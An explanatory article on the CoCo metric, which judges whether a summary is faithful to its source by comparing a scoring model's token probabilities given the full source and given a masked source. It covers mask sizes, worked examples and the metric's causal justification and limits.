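# The CoCo Metric: Judging a Summary's Faithfulness by Masking Its Source

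## What summary faithfulness means and how a model assigns likelihood

CoCo, short for Counterfactual Consistency, is an automatic metric that scores how well a source document supports a summary of it. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) proposed the metric in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. It compares the probability a summarization model assigns to the summary's words given the full document with the probability it assigns when the relevant parts of the document are hidden. A large fall in probability suggests that the words depend on the document, while a small fall suggests that the model would have predicted them anyway.

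CoCo addresses a problem with abstractive summarizers, which can write things that the source does not support. They write new sentences, which lets them paraphrase and condense, whereas extractive summarizers copy whole sentences from the source and so rarely misstate it.

### Faithfulness, factuality and kinds of error

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented item:

> Road officials closed a bridge near Bergen on Tuesday after the inspector Ingrid Dahl found cracks in two of its cables. Repairs will take six weeks, according to Per Lunde, a spokesman for the contractor. Ferries will carry traffic until then.

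Here are four summaries of it. Assume that the item is accurate and that no lorry was involved.

| Summary | Does the item support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge near Bergen will stay closed for six weeks. | Yes | Yes |
| Per Lunde found cracks in the cables of a bridge near Bergen. | No: intrinsic error | No |
| A bridge near Bergen has closed after a lorry damaged its cables. | No: extrinsic error | No |
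| A bridge near Bergen, Norway's second-largest city, has closed. | No: extrinsic error | Yes |

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines faithfulness in a way that allows paraphrase and anything that follows from the source. A summary is factual if what it says about the world is true. If the newspaper had got the length of the repairs wrong, the six-week summary would still be faithful, but it would be false.

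Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Xie and colleagues call faithfulness "factual consistency". In *BARTScore*, Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) call the same property "factuality" and define it as containing only statements that the source entails.

An intrinsic error misuses material from the source, such as crediting Lunde with finding the cracks when Dahl found them. An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain, such as the lorry. The remark that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city is also extrinsic, although it is true, and researchers disagree about whether such additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve the summary, but found that true additions are rare. In the best system they studied, over 90% of the unsupported content was wrong. A faithfulness metric should still penalize the Bergen remark, since the item doesn't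 include the city's size.

Telling intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones takes some care. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. By their definition, a journalist who writes "President Obama" in a summary has made an intrinsic error, even though the phrase is true. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid annotators to add errors of a given kind to summaries, then had to relabel 16% of the results. One annotator, asked for an extrinsic error, wrote that floods had "pummeled" St Louis. The article used that word about storms, so the error was intrinsic.

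### How a summarizer gives a text a probability

Summarizers such as BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the whole source at once and turns it into a set of vectors. The decoder then produces the summary from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens already produced to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With the Bergen item in the encoder and "A bridge near" already produced, most of the probability should fall on "Bergen". Without the item, it would spread over many place names.

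The probability of a whole summary is the product of these steps. Write $x$ for the source, $y_t$ for the summary's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it and $m$ for the summary's length:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is about 0.086. A sixth token at 0.9 would lower it to 0.078, so longer texts get smaller products even when each token is likely. Products of many small numbers are also awkward to handle, so people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Yuan and colleagues use that sum, with equal weight on each token, as a metric called BARTScore. It is the standard example of plain likelihood, meaning the summary's probability given the full source, with nothing subtracted.

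A model can assign a likelihood to a summary it didn't write by using teacher forcing, which began as a training method. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces the name to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. During training, the decoder receives the previous word of a human-written summary at each step, even if it would have predicted a different one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the summary's next word more probable. When the model generates freely, it receives its own last word instead, so an early mistake can lead it increasingly far from the texts it trained on.

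Scoring an existing summary means running the decoder as in training, but without updating the model. Take the summary "Per Lunde found cracks". The decoder first receives the source and no summary words, and assigns a probability to "Per". It then also receives "Per" and assigns a probability to "Lunde", and so on to the end. If the model favors "Ingrid" as the first word, "Per" gets a low probability, but the decoder still receives "Per" when scoring the next word. A transformer, the type of network that BART uses, can compute all these probabilities in a single pass because its decoder prevents each position from using later ones.

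So a model can score any text, including text written by a human. Xie and colleagues score each summary with a different model from the one that wrote it, because a summarizer's probabilities could be biased in favour of its own output.

Each of these probabilities is conditional on the words before it, including any mistakes. After "Norway's second-largest", the word "city" is almost certain, and the item about the bridge has little effect on its probability. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, point out that whether a token is right or wrong also depends on its context. For example, "Lunde" is a mistake before "found cracks" but correct before "said that repairs would take six weeks".

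A high probability can therefore come from the source or from language patterns the model learned in training. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", where a simple language model trained on the Daily Mail would fill in "cancer" without seeing the article. CoCo's subtraction is an attempt to separate these two influences.

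### Word overlap and other checkers

For most of the field's history, the usual score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words, word pairs or longest word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE does not use the source. Suppose the reference is "A bridge near Bergen will stay closed for six weeks". An otherwise identical summary that puts the bridge near Oslo shares nine of the ten words, while the faithful summary "Cracked cables have shut a Bergen crossing until repairs finish" shares only two.

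Real systems produce the same effect. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A summarizer wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets the party, the first name and the outcome wrong. The sentence still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap, out of 100), well above the system's average of 30.0 over the study's 500 articles.

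Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) observe in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that a reference summary can also contain unsupported content, and that ROUGE then gives a higher score to a summary that repeats it.

Two kinds of checker compare the summary with the source directly. Entailment checkers use a classifier to estimate whether the source implies the summary. Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary, the source or both, and test whether the answers from the two texts match.

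### Two news datasets

Most of the evidence on CoCo comes from two collections of news articles with summaries, and they differ in ways that affect the results.

CNN/DailyMail began as a test of reading comprehension. Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, each with the publisher's bullet-point summary, and other researchers later adapted the collection for summarization. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version in which articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56, spread over three or four sentences. The summaries stay close to the article's wording. Using an article's first three sentences as its summary scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.5 for the paper's best model.

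XSum, short for extreme summarization, is harder. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles and used the introductory sentence of each as the summary of the rest. About 36% of the words in these summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For word pairs, the share is 83%, compared with about 54%. Katwe and colleagues recently checked 50 articles from each collection and found similar rates for single words, 39% and 17%.

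Much of the new wording in XSum is unsupported, though new wording is not necessarily an error. XSum removes a journalist's opening sentence from the article and uses it as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains a detail that the rest of the article never repeats. The reference for the Goldsmith article, for example, gives the election year, 2016, which is not in the remaining text. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark the unsupported words in 500 XSum references and in the output of four summarizers, and counted a summary as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

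| Summaries of XSum articles | With an intrinsic error | With an extrinsic error | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Four summarizers (range) | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |

Overall, the human references are about as unfaithful as the machine summaries, but their errors differ in kind. The journalists seldom garbled what was in the article, and the models did so more than twice as often. Ma and colleagues left XSum out of their benchmark because of these references. The references are a more serious problem for a likelihood-based metric, because a scoring model trained on XSum has learned from thousands of examples in which the source did not support the word it was trained to predict. This is a reason to expect its probabilities to be a poorer guide to faithfulness on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

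### How researchers test a metric

The most common test of a metric is its correlation with human ratings. Annotators rate a set of summaries for faithfulness, the metric scores the same set, and a coefficient between −1 and 1 measures the agreement, where 0 means none. Some papers report the coefficient as a percentage, so 40 means 0.40. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between ratings and scores is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. If people rate three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.92.

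On the XSum annotations of Maynez and colleagues, ROUGE had a Spearman correlation with faithfulness of only 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the variant. An entailment classifier reached 0.43. Their question-answering checker reached 0.04, which they attributed to compounding errors. The question generator wrote questions containing the summary's own mistakes, and the answering model still happened to find matching answers in the article.

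Correlation is limited evidence for a metric because machine-written summaries differ in length, style and number of errors as well as in faithfulness, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the metric's scores. To avoid this problem, Ma and colleagues built BUMP, a set of 889 matched pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair is the CNN/DailyMail reference, and the other is the same text with a single error that a person introduced through a minimal edit.

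Matched pairs let us test a metric directly by its ordering rate, the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful summary above the unfaithful one. Ma and colleagues call this consistency, a term easily confused with factual consistency. The other common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, regardless of which articles they summarize. Guessing gives 50% on either measure.

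The ordering rate and the AUC can differ greatly. Suppose a metric gives the faithful and the edited summary of one article 0.62 and 0.58, those of a second article 0.45 and 0.41, and those of a third 0.31 and 0.27. The faithful summary scores higher for every article, so the ordering rate is 100%. But comparing each faithful summary with each edited one across all three articles gives nine pairs, and the faithful summary scores higher in only six, for an AUC of 67%, because the scores vary more from article to article than between the two summaries of the same article.

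This happens with actual metrics, in both directions. On the larger part of BUMP, where annotators planted errors of a prescribed type, a question-answering checker called Q² ranked eleventh of twelve metrics by ordering rate but second by AUC. Choosing between two candidate summaries of the same article requires a high ordering rate. Flagging unfaithful summaries in a mixed stream requires a cut-off that works across articles, so a metric with a low AUC is of little use for that, even if its ordering rate is high.

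## How CoCo computes its score

Computing CoCo takes a source document, a summary of it and a scoring model that can assign probabilities to the summary's words. Xie and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Pick out the summary's key tokens, which are content words such as nouns and verbs.
2. Find the parts of the source that relate to the key tokens and hide them. This gives the masked source.
3. Run the scoring model on the summary twice by teacher forcing, once with the full source and once with the masked source, and note the probability of each key token in both runs.
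4. For each key token, subtract the masked-source probability from the full-source probability, then average the results.

As a formula:

$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|} \sum_{y_t \in Y'} \Big[\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') \,\Big]$$

Here $Y'$ is the set of key tokens and $|Y'|$ is its size. As before, $y_t$ is the summary's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the summary before it, and $x$ is the full source. $x'$ is the masked source. The expression in brackets is the drop in a single token's likelihood.

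The whole summary stays the same in both runs, and only the source differs. When the model reaches "cables" in "cracks in its cables", it has already received "cracks in its" both times.

Each drop lies between −1 and 1, and so does the average. A drop is negative when hiding part of the source makes a word more likely. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023) give an example from their own similar metric, MUFASSA, in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*. A summary named the leader of Scottish Labour as Kezia Dugdale, and they count the first name as unfaithful to the article. "Kezia" had a probability of 0.924 with the full article and 0.949 with the article's names masked, a drop of −0.025. By likelihood alone, the word would have scored as very well supported.

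CoCo subtracts probabilities, whereas BARTScore adds up their logarithms, which affects how much each word counts. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 contributes 0.4 to the sum. A fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 is a hundredfold change, but it contributes less than 0.02. On a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold fall would count almost eight times as much as the first. A drop also can't be larger than the probability the word had with the full source. So a rare synonym that the scoring model finds unlikely adds little to the score, however faithful it is and whatever the mask hides. Xie and colleagues mention perplexity and uncertainty as alternatives, but chose token probabilities as effective and convenient.

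### Which words count

Xie and colleagues leave out tokens such as conjunctions and punctuation because these are usually much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, and their probabilities would dominate the score. The subtraction already solves part of this problem, since a word that is equally easy to predict in both runs contributes about zero. But the score is an average, so if half of a summary's tokens contributed zero, they would halve its score, and a wordy summary would score below a terse one with the same content.

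A part-of-speech tagger from spaCy, an open-source language toolkit, picks out the key tokens. Xie and colleagues give nouns and verbs as examples but no full list, and suggest adapting the choice to the task. For radiology reports, one could count only disease names.

Counting only nouns and verbs as key tokens leaves out "six" in "six weeks" and the word "not," so CoCo can miss some common errors. If a summary of the Bergen item said the repairs would take nine weeks, the score would not include a probability drop for "nine." The wrong number could affect the score only by changing the probabilities of the words after it, and "weeks" follows either number naturally.

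### Which model does the scoring

The main experiments use BART, trained further on CNN/DailyMail to score summaries of those articles and on XSum to score summaries of BBC articles. Xie and colleagues kept the scoring model separate from the summarizer to avoid bias, but the two are barely separate in one of their three tests. The summaries in QAGS-XSUM, a human-rated set, came from BART and were scored by BART trained on XSum.

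T5, PEGASUS and a summarizer built on BERT were also tried as scoring models. Any of them can be used in principle, but each assigns its own probabilities to a summary's words, so a CoCo value of 0.3 means little unless the reader knows which model and mask produced it.

### Why the source is masked and not removed

The simplest way to find out what a model would predict without the source is to give it an empty one. Xie and colleagues rejected this because a summarizer has never trained on empty documents, and in practice it may give almost zero probability to every token. Subtracting zero changes nothing, so CoCo would fall back to plain likelihood averaged over the key tokens. (Cao and colleagues later got useful scores from an empty source, using a second summarizer that they trained on such inputs.)

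Masking keeps the document in place and replaces the hidden words with a special symbol. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the CoCo paper, explains that most models of this type were pre-trained on text with the mask symbol in place of some words, so a document with gaps is closer to their training data than no document at all.

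*CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) objects that the masked document still isn't fluent, because it is full of gaps, so the model's expectations about normal language still affect the score. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input, when all of it should come from the missing information. The objection is more plausible because the scoring models were trained further on ordinary, unmasked articles after pre-training. *CoP* adds that it is hard to decide which words to mask.

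### Four mask sizes

Xie and colleagues tried four answers to that problem. Take this summary of the Bergen item, which contains an invented lorry:

> Officials shut a Bergen bridge after a lorry damaged its cables.

Its key tokens are "officials", "shut", "Bergen", "bridge", "lorry", "damaged" and "cables". Ignoring case, only "officials", "Bergen", "bridge" and "cables" appear in the item, all in its opening sentence. The blanks below show what each mask removes from that sentence.

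| Mask | What it hides | What is left of the opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Each matching word | Road ___ closed a ___ near ___ on Tuesday after the inspector Ingrid Dahl found cracks in two of its ___. |
| Span | Five tokens, with the matching word in the middle | ___ after the inspector Ingrid Dahl found cracks in two ___ |
| Sentence | Every sentence with a matching word | Nothing |
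| Document | Everything | Nothing |

The sentence mask leaves the rest of the item readable, so the model can still use the details that repairs will take six weeks and that ferries will carry traffic, which the document mask also hides.

If the mask is too small, the model can work out the hidden words from what surrounds them. Even a word the source fully supports then shows a misleadingly small drop in probability. In the CoCo paper's coffee example, the article reports that people with a variation in a gene called PDSS2 tend to drink fewer cups of coffee, and the next sentence suggests that the gene reduces the ability of cells to break down caffeine. The summary says that researchers have found a gene that seems to curb coffee consumption. A token mask hides "gene" and "coffee" but leaves "fewer cups of", from which the model can guess "coffee". A span mask also hides "cups of" but leaves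 "caffeine" in the next sentence. A sentence mask removes all of these clues because it hides both sentences, each of which contains "gene".

A model that learned to fill gaps in pre-training should be good at this kind of reconstruction. Its familiarity with masked text makes masking preferable to an empty source, but that familiarity also makes the smallest masks less effective.

Xie and colleagues warn that masking too much of the source can weaken the effect of the language prior and push the probabilities of all the summary's tokens towards zero. Suppose a scoring model was trained on many stories about lorries hitting bridges and tends to predict "lorry" whenever an article is about a damaged bridge. CoCo can detect this tendency only if the model still gives "lorry" a high probability when the source is masked, so the masked source must still indicate the topic. If everything is hidden,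 the probability of "lorry" falls along with that of "cables", and CoCo can't tell that "lorry" was guessed from the topic rather than drawn from the article.

The best mask size is a compromise. Masking sentences gave scores that agreed best with human ratings on two of the three test sets, and masking spans did on the third.

### A worked example

Here is the lorry summary again under the sentence mask, with invented probabilities.

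| Key token | With the full source | With the masked source | Likelihood drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| shut | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Bergen | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| bridge | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| lorry | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| damaged | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| cables | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.09** | **0.26** |

The drops add up to 1.81, and dividing by seven gives a CoCo score of 0.26.

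"Bridge" has a much higher likelihood than "Bergen", but the likelihood of "Bergen" drops more when the source is masked. "Bridge" is still a reasonable guess after "Officials shut a Bergen" because the masked source still mentions ferries and repairs, whereas nothing left in it points to Bergen.

The two fabricated words contribute nothing to the total. Without them, the other five would average 0.36, so the fabrication lowers the summary's score by about 0.10. The effect is smaller in a longer summary. If the same two words sat among eighteen supported key tokens that also averaged 0.36, the score would fall only to 0.33. A single error in a long summary can therefore be hard to tell apart from ordinary differences between texts, which is a reason to look at the drops word by word as well as at the average.

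### The Tiger Woods case

The CoCo paper also gives a real example. In a news article, Tiger Woods says that he is fit to try for a fifth Masters title, having practised over 11 holes at Augusta National on Monday. The summary reads: "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." Xie and colleagues print the drops for three of its words:

| Word | Likelihood drop |
|---|---|
| American | 0.0251 |
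| Augusta | 0.4115 |
| Monday | 0.6346 |

The three values average 0.357, or 0.523 without "American". Neither average is the summary's CoCo score, because "completed", "holes" and "practice" should also count as key tokens, and the paper doesn't report their values.

This is the same kind of addition as the remark that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city. Woods is American, but Xie and colleagues find nothing in the article from which to infer that, and CoCo rightly gives the addition a low score.

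They explain the low value by saying that the model probably produced "American" from its language prior, but the drop alone can't establish that. A drop of about 0.025 could come from probabilities of 0.600 and 0.575, which would mean the word was likely with or without the evidence, or from 0.030 and 0.005, which would mean it was unlikely either way. Similarly, "Kezia" was almost certain in both runs and the invented "lorry" was unlikely in both, but CoCo scores them alike because both drops are close to zero. Telling such cases apart requires the two probabilities, which the paper doesn't report for "American".

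### What exact word matching implies

Cao and colleagues describe CoCo's masking as exact word matching, and suspect that it removes too little information when a summary is abstractive. Three key tokens in the lorry summary match nothing in the item, so none of them causes any masking itself. "Shut" is a fair paraphrase of "closed", while "lorry" and "damaged" are part of the invented content, but the matching step treats all three the same way.

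All three still get a score because Xie and colleagues combine the material that all the key tokens match into one masked source and use it for every key token. In the example, "shut" has a drop of 0.18 because the matches for "officials", "Bergen", "bridge" and "cables" caused the sentence containing "closed" to be masked. Under a token mask, "closed" would have stayed visible and the drop for "shut" would probably have been much smaller.

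So a paraphrase depends on its neighbours. Consider another faithful summary of the item:

> Officials shut a Bergen bridge, and boats will replace it.

"Boats" is based on the item's last sentence, which is about ferries. No key token matches a word in that sentence, so it stays unmasked under the sentence mask, and the model can infer "boats" equally well in both runs. The drop will be close to zero, as it was for "lorry".

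In the extreme case, no key token matches anything:

> Motorists must sail while workers mend a damaged crossing.

The wording is strange, but the item supports it. Because none of the summary's nouns or verbs appear in the item, the token, span and sentence masks hide nothing. The masked source is then identical to the full source, so every drop is zero, as is the CoCo score. Real summaries will seldom share no nouns or verbs with their source. But over a third of the words in XSum's reference summaries don't appear in the article, so partial versions of the problem should be common there.

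Exact matching can also hide too much. The verb "said" may occur in half the sentences of a news article. If it counts as a key token, a single use in the summary can make a sentence mask hide much of the article. The amount of hidden text therefore depends on the summary's wording, and two summaries of the same article are usually scored with different masked sources.

Finally, a word can appear in the source and still be used wrongly in the summary. Suppose a summary falsely says "Per Lunde found cracks in the cables of a bridge near Bergen". "Lunde" matches the sentence about the contractor's spokesman, so the sentence mask hides that sentence. Given the full item, the model assigns "Lunde" a probability close to 1 after "Per". Without that sentence, the probability is much lower. The wrong name may therefore have one of the largest drops in the summary.

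Other researchers have replaced the matching step. Cao and colleagues score names by masking every name in the document, whether or not it appears in the summary. Dong and colleagues, who apply the subtraction while a model is generating text, choose which words to mask separately for each summary token. They mask the source tokens with the largest cross-attention weights, which determine how much the decoder draws on each source token at a given step. Both methods can hide the evidence for a paraphrase even when the two share no words, though attention is only an indirect sign of what a prediction depends on.

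### Cost and requirements

CoCo needs two forward passes of the scoring model per summary, plus a quick run of the tagger. It doesn't need a question generator, a question answerer or an entailment classifier, and Xie and colleagues present this convenience as one of its main advantages. MUFASSA needs four passes, because Cao and colleagues sort the summary's tokens into three groups and prepare a different altered source for each. Dong and colleagues choose a new mask for every token, which requires processing a new masked document at every step.

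The scoring model must output the probability of tokens that the user supplies, including ones it would never have generated itself. A model running on one's own computer can do this, but a service that returns only generated text cannot. The summarizer doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it can be a closed system.

The paper's first author, under the username xieyxclack, posted an implementation in the GitHub repository *Factual CoCo*. The code uses spaCy's small English model for tagging and the versions of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum for scoring. A setting selects one of the four masks, and users can also write their own.

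Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, report that they confirmed the original summarization results using a different software library, Hugging Face's Transformers. They then adapted the procedure to long-form question answering, in which a system retrieves documents and writes a paragraph from them. The answer replaces the summary, and the retrieved documents, joined together, replace the source. To measure how much an answer depends on the retrieved documents, they compute CoCo once with those documents and once with random ones, then subtract the second score from the first.

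## The causal argument and what it assumes

Xie and colleagues justify CoCo's subtraction with a causal argument. A summary's words depend partly on the source document and partly on the summarizer's language prior. Words that depend more on the source should be more likely to be faithful, so subtracting the prior's effect should leave a measure of faithfulness.

### From a causal graph to a subtraction

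A causal graph uses arrows to show what influences what. The graph in the CoCo paper has four parts: the facts of the event ($C$), the source document ($X$), the language prior ($K$) and the summary ($Y$). It has four arrows:

- $C \to X$: the article reports what happened.
- $K \to X$: the article's wording also depends on general knowledge of language.
- $X \to Y$: the summarizer encodes the article and draws on it.
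- $K \to Y$: the summarizer also draws on expectations from its training, which supply grammar and sometimes content.

No arrow runs from $C$ to $Y$, so the facts can reach the summary only through the article. The graph is therefore about faithfulness, not factuality. If a summary says that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city and the article doesn't, the claim is true but can only have come from $K$. The prior can also introduce errors. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model trained on text that often contains "green leaves" may write that phrase when summarizing an article about red maple leaves.

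Write $Y_{x,k}$ for the outcome when the summarizer has both the source and the prior, and mark a missing cause with an asterisk. The total effect compares having both with having neither:

$$E_{\text{total}} = Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$$

The effect of the prior compares having only the prior with having neither:

$$E_K = Y_{x^*,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect of the source:

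$$E_X = E_{\text{total}} - E_K = Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k}$$

The outcome with neither cause cancels, which is convenient because the prior is part of the model's weights and nobody can run a trained summarizer without it. Both remaining terms come from ordinary runs of the model. CoCo uses a token's probability as the outcome, replaces the missing source $x^*$ with the masked source $x'$, and averages over the key tokens.

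A more direct measure of the source's effect would be $Y_{x,k^*} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$, the gain from adding the source when there is no prior. Xie and colleagues reject it as impractical. It agrees with $E_X$ only if the source and the prior contribute separately, and often they don't. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, examined a BART summary of an article about London's mayoral election. When they masked "Khan" in the article, the probability of "Sadiq" in the summary fell from 0.97 to 0.38. The passage they quote calls the candidate only "Mr Khan", so the surname may well have led the model to supply the first name from prior knowledge. If so, the prediction depended on both the source and the prior, and $E_X$ attributes all of that joint contribution to the source.

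The argument is well supported as a claim about the scoring model. A drug trial can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but anyone can run the same model on the original and masked versions of an article, so the drop in the model's probabilities is the effect of the mask. The argument is weaker as an account of where a summary's words came from. The graph describes how a summarizer writes, but the scoring model is usually a different one, so a small drop is little evidence of why the original summarizer chose a word.

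### The earlier version for questions about images

The derivation closely follows the one in *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which Xie and colleagues cite as a 2020 preprint. In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. On one early dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to about 40% of questions about sport, and "yes" was right for about 90% of questions that began "Do you see a". A system that has learned such habits may say that the bananas in a picture are yellow when they are green.

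Niu and colleagues trained a model with separate branches for the question, the image and the two combined. They score each possible answer using all three branches, subtract its score when only the question is available, and choose the answer with the largest difference. "Yellow" scores well even without the image, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage, while "green" keeps the part of its score that comes from the image.

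One test used a dataset in which the common answers differ deliberately between training and testing, so a system that favors the answers common in training will often be wrong. Training with the extra branches raised one system's accuracy from 37.1% to 48.3%, and the subtraction raised it further to 55.1%. On a standard dataset without this mismatch, the full method scored 60.9%, compared with 63.1% for the original system. Removing the prior can therefore reduce accuracy when the prior is right.

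The results also depended heavily on how Niu and colleagues represented a missing input. Their main version treated all answers as equally likely. When they used the answer frequencies from the training data instead, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 38.1%. CoCo requires a similar choice about what to give the summarizer when the source is withheld.

CoCo subtracts probabilities, whereas Niu and colleagues subtract logarithms. CoCo also masks the source separately for each summary, whereas they compare all the possible answers to a question against the same run without the image.

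### From dependence to support

Even a perfect measure of how much a summary's words depend on the source would not measure whether the source supports them. A word can depend on the source and still misrepresent it, or be faithful to the source but easy to guess without it. The Bergen item has an example of each.

| | Large drop | Small drop |
|---|---|---|
| **The item supports the word** | "Bergen" in "Officials shut a Bergen bridge": little except the item points to this city | "closed" in "Ferries will carry traffic while the bridge is closed": the words before it are enough |
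| **The item does not support the word** | "Lunde" in "Per Lunde found cracks": the name is in the item, but Dahl found the cracks | "lorry" in "after a lorry damaged its cables": the item never mentions one |

CoCo handles "Bergen" and "lorry" correctly. It gives too much credit to "Lunde" and too little to "closed".

A swapped name can have a large drop because the source makes the name more likely without making the statement true. Xu and Durrett found a similar case involving a whole event. An article reported that Valegro, the horse of the Olympic dressage champion Charlotte Dujardin, would retire after the Rio Games, but BART wrote that Dujardin was retiring. Xu and Durrett showed the model the article's sentences singly and in pairs to see which ones it needed to predict the next word of the summary. Each sentence they print gave that word a probability of 0.01 or less on its own,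 and the model needed two of them together, so the incorrect summary drew heavily on the article.

The same thing can happen with numbers. One article used by Ma and colleagues valued a drug seizure at more than $105 million and also mentioned 250 kilograms of cocaine. An annotator changed the value in the summary to $250 million. If CoCo included numbers in its score, the 250 kilograms could make "250" more likely with the article than without it, giving the wrong value a positive drop. Ma and colleagues found that intrinsic errors like this one are hard for faithfulness metrics in general to detect.

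The drop for "closed" is small because CoCo subtracts the prior. Niu and colleagues distinguish useful parts of a prior from harmful ones. For example, the words "what color" rightly limit the answers to colors, while the usual color of bananas can mislead. CoCo doesn't make this distinction, so a correct expectation reduces a word's score as much as a false one would.

Xie and colleagues claim only that words relying on the source are more likely to be faithful, so the inference's reliability depends on how common the exceptions are. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, extrinsic errors, which are invented content, were more than three times as common as intrinsic ones. This favors CoCo, because the probability of invented content should drop only slightly when the source is masked.

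### The scoring model stands in for a reader

Whether an article supports a summary depends only on the two texts, but the size of the drop also depends on the scoring model. A weak model may give a fair paraphrase a low probability in both runs. A model's probabilities may also be affected by parts of the article that are not evidence for the summary.

*Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences* (2022) raises this problem for plain likelihood, since sentences with no bearing on a summary can still change its probability. For a dataset with annotations of the relevant sentences, the paper trains BART to write summaries from those sentences alone. When a system selects sentences before it writes, this BART model scores the summary against only the selected sentences.

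CoCo's subtraction may also cancel much of an irrelevant sentence's influence if that sentence stays visible in both runs. But if the sentence shares a noun with the summary, a sentence mask hides it, and its influence becomes part of the drop.

Deciding how much inference counts as support is also difficult. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, compared two models on short biographies written from tables of facts. One model had the table as input and the other did not. The method flags a word if the model without the table gave it the higher probability and the model with the table ranked a different word first. In CoCo's terms, such a word has a negative drop. Suppose the table lists a man's profession as writer but omits his nationality, and the biography calls him "a french writer". After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability, which leaves less for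 "french" than the other model gives it.

This comparison can recognize inferences that word matching would miss. One biography described Ozren Nedoklan as "a yugoslav footballer and manager". The table contained neither his occupation nor the word "yugoslav", so a word-overlap measure marked the sentence as largely unsupported. The two-model method flagged nothing. Filippova explains that the names of his clubs imply that he was a footballer, and that the table listed his years as a manager. But the method also accepted "yugoslav", and a person's clubs are much weaker evidence of nationality than of profession. The drop in probability alone does not distinguish a safe inference from a plausible guess, because a model can use the same clue for both.

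### What the mask removes

The causal derivation compares running the model with the source to running it without the source. CoCo masks part of the source instead of removing it, so anything the mask leaves visible counts as part of the prior. For the drop in a word's probability to measure support, the mask must hide all the evidence for that word and leave everything else intact.

The "Kezia" example by Cao and colleagues shows how much this matters. The same summary says that Dugdale "will make decisions" about her party's future. They count "make" as faithful but not "Kezia", and they give the probability of each word under four versions of the article, so the drops in probability can be calculated by subtraction.

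| Version of the article | "make" | Drop | "Kezia" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.168 | | 0.924 | |
| Names masked | 0.219 | −0.051 | 0.949 | −0.025 |
| Words shuffled | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.846 | 0.078 |
| Empty | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.730 | 0.194 |

Only shuffling the article gives the faithful word the larger drop. With an empty article, "Kezia" has the largest drop in the table. Cao and colleagues get a clear separation, 0.160 against −0.025, by shuffling the article when scoring verbs and masking its names when scoring names. The result therefore depends as much on what is hidden as on the words being scored.

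The damage to the input may not be a large problem. Despite Xie and colleagues' worry about empty sources, Xu and Durrett found that BART summarizers worked well with no input, very little input or incomplete sentences. They also compared several methods for finding the influential parts of an article, and got similar results whether they removed whole sentences or masked single words, although only removing whole sentences leaves grammatical text.

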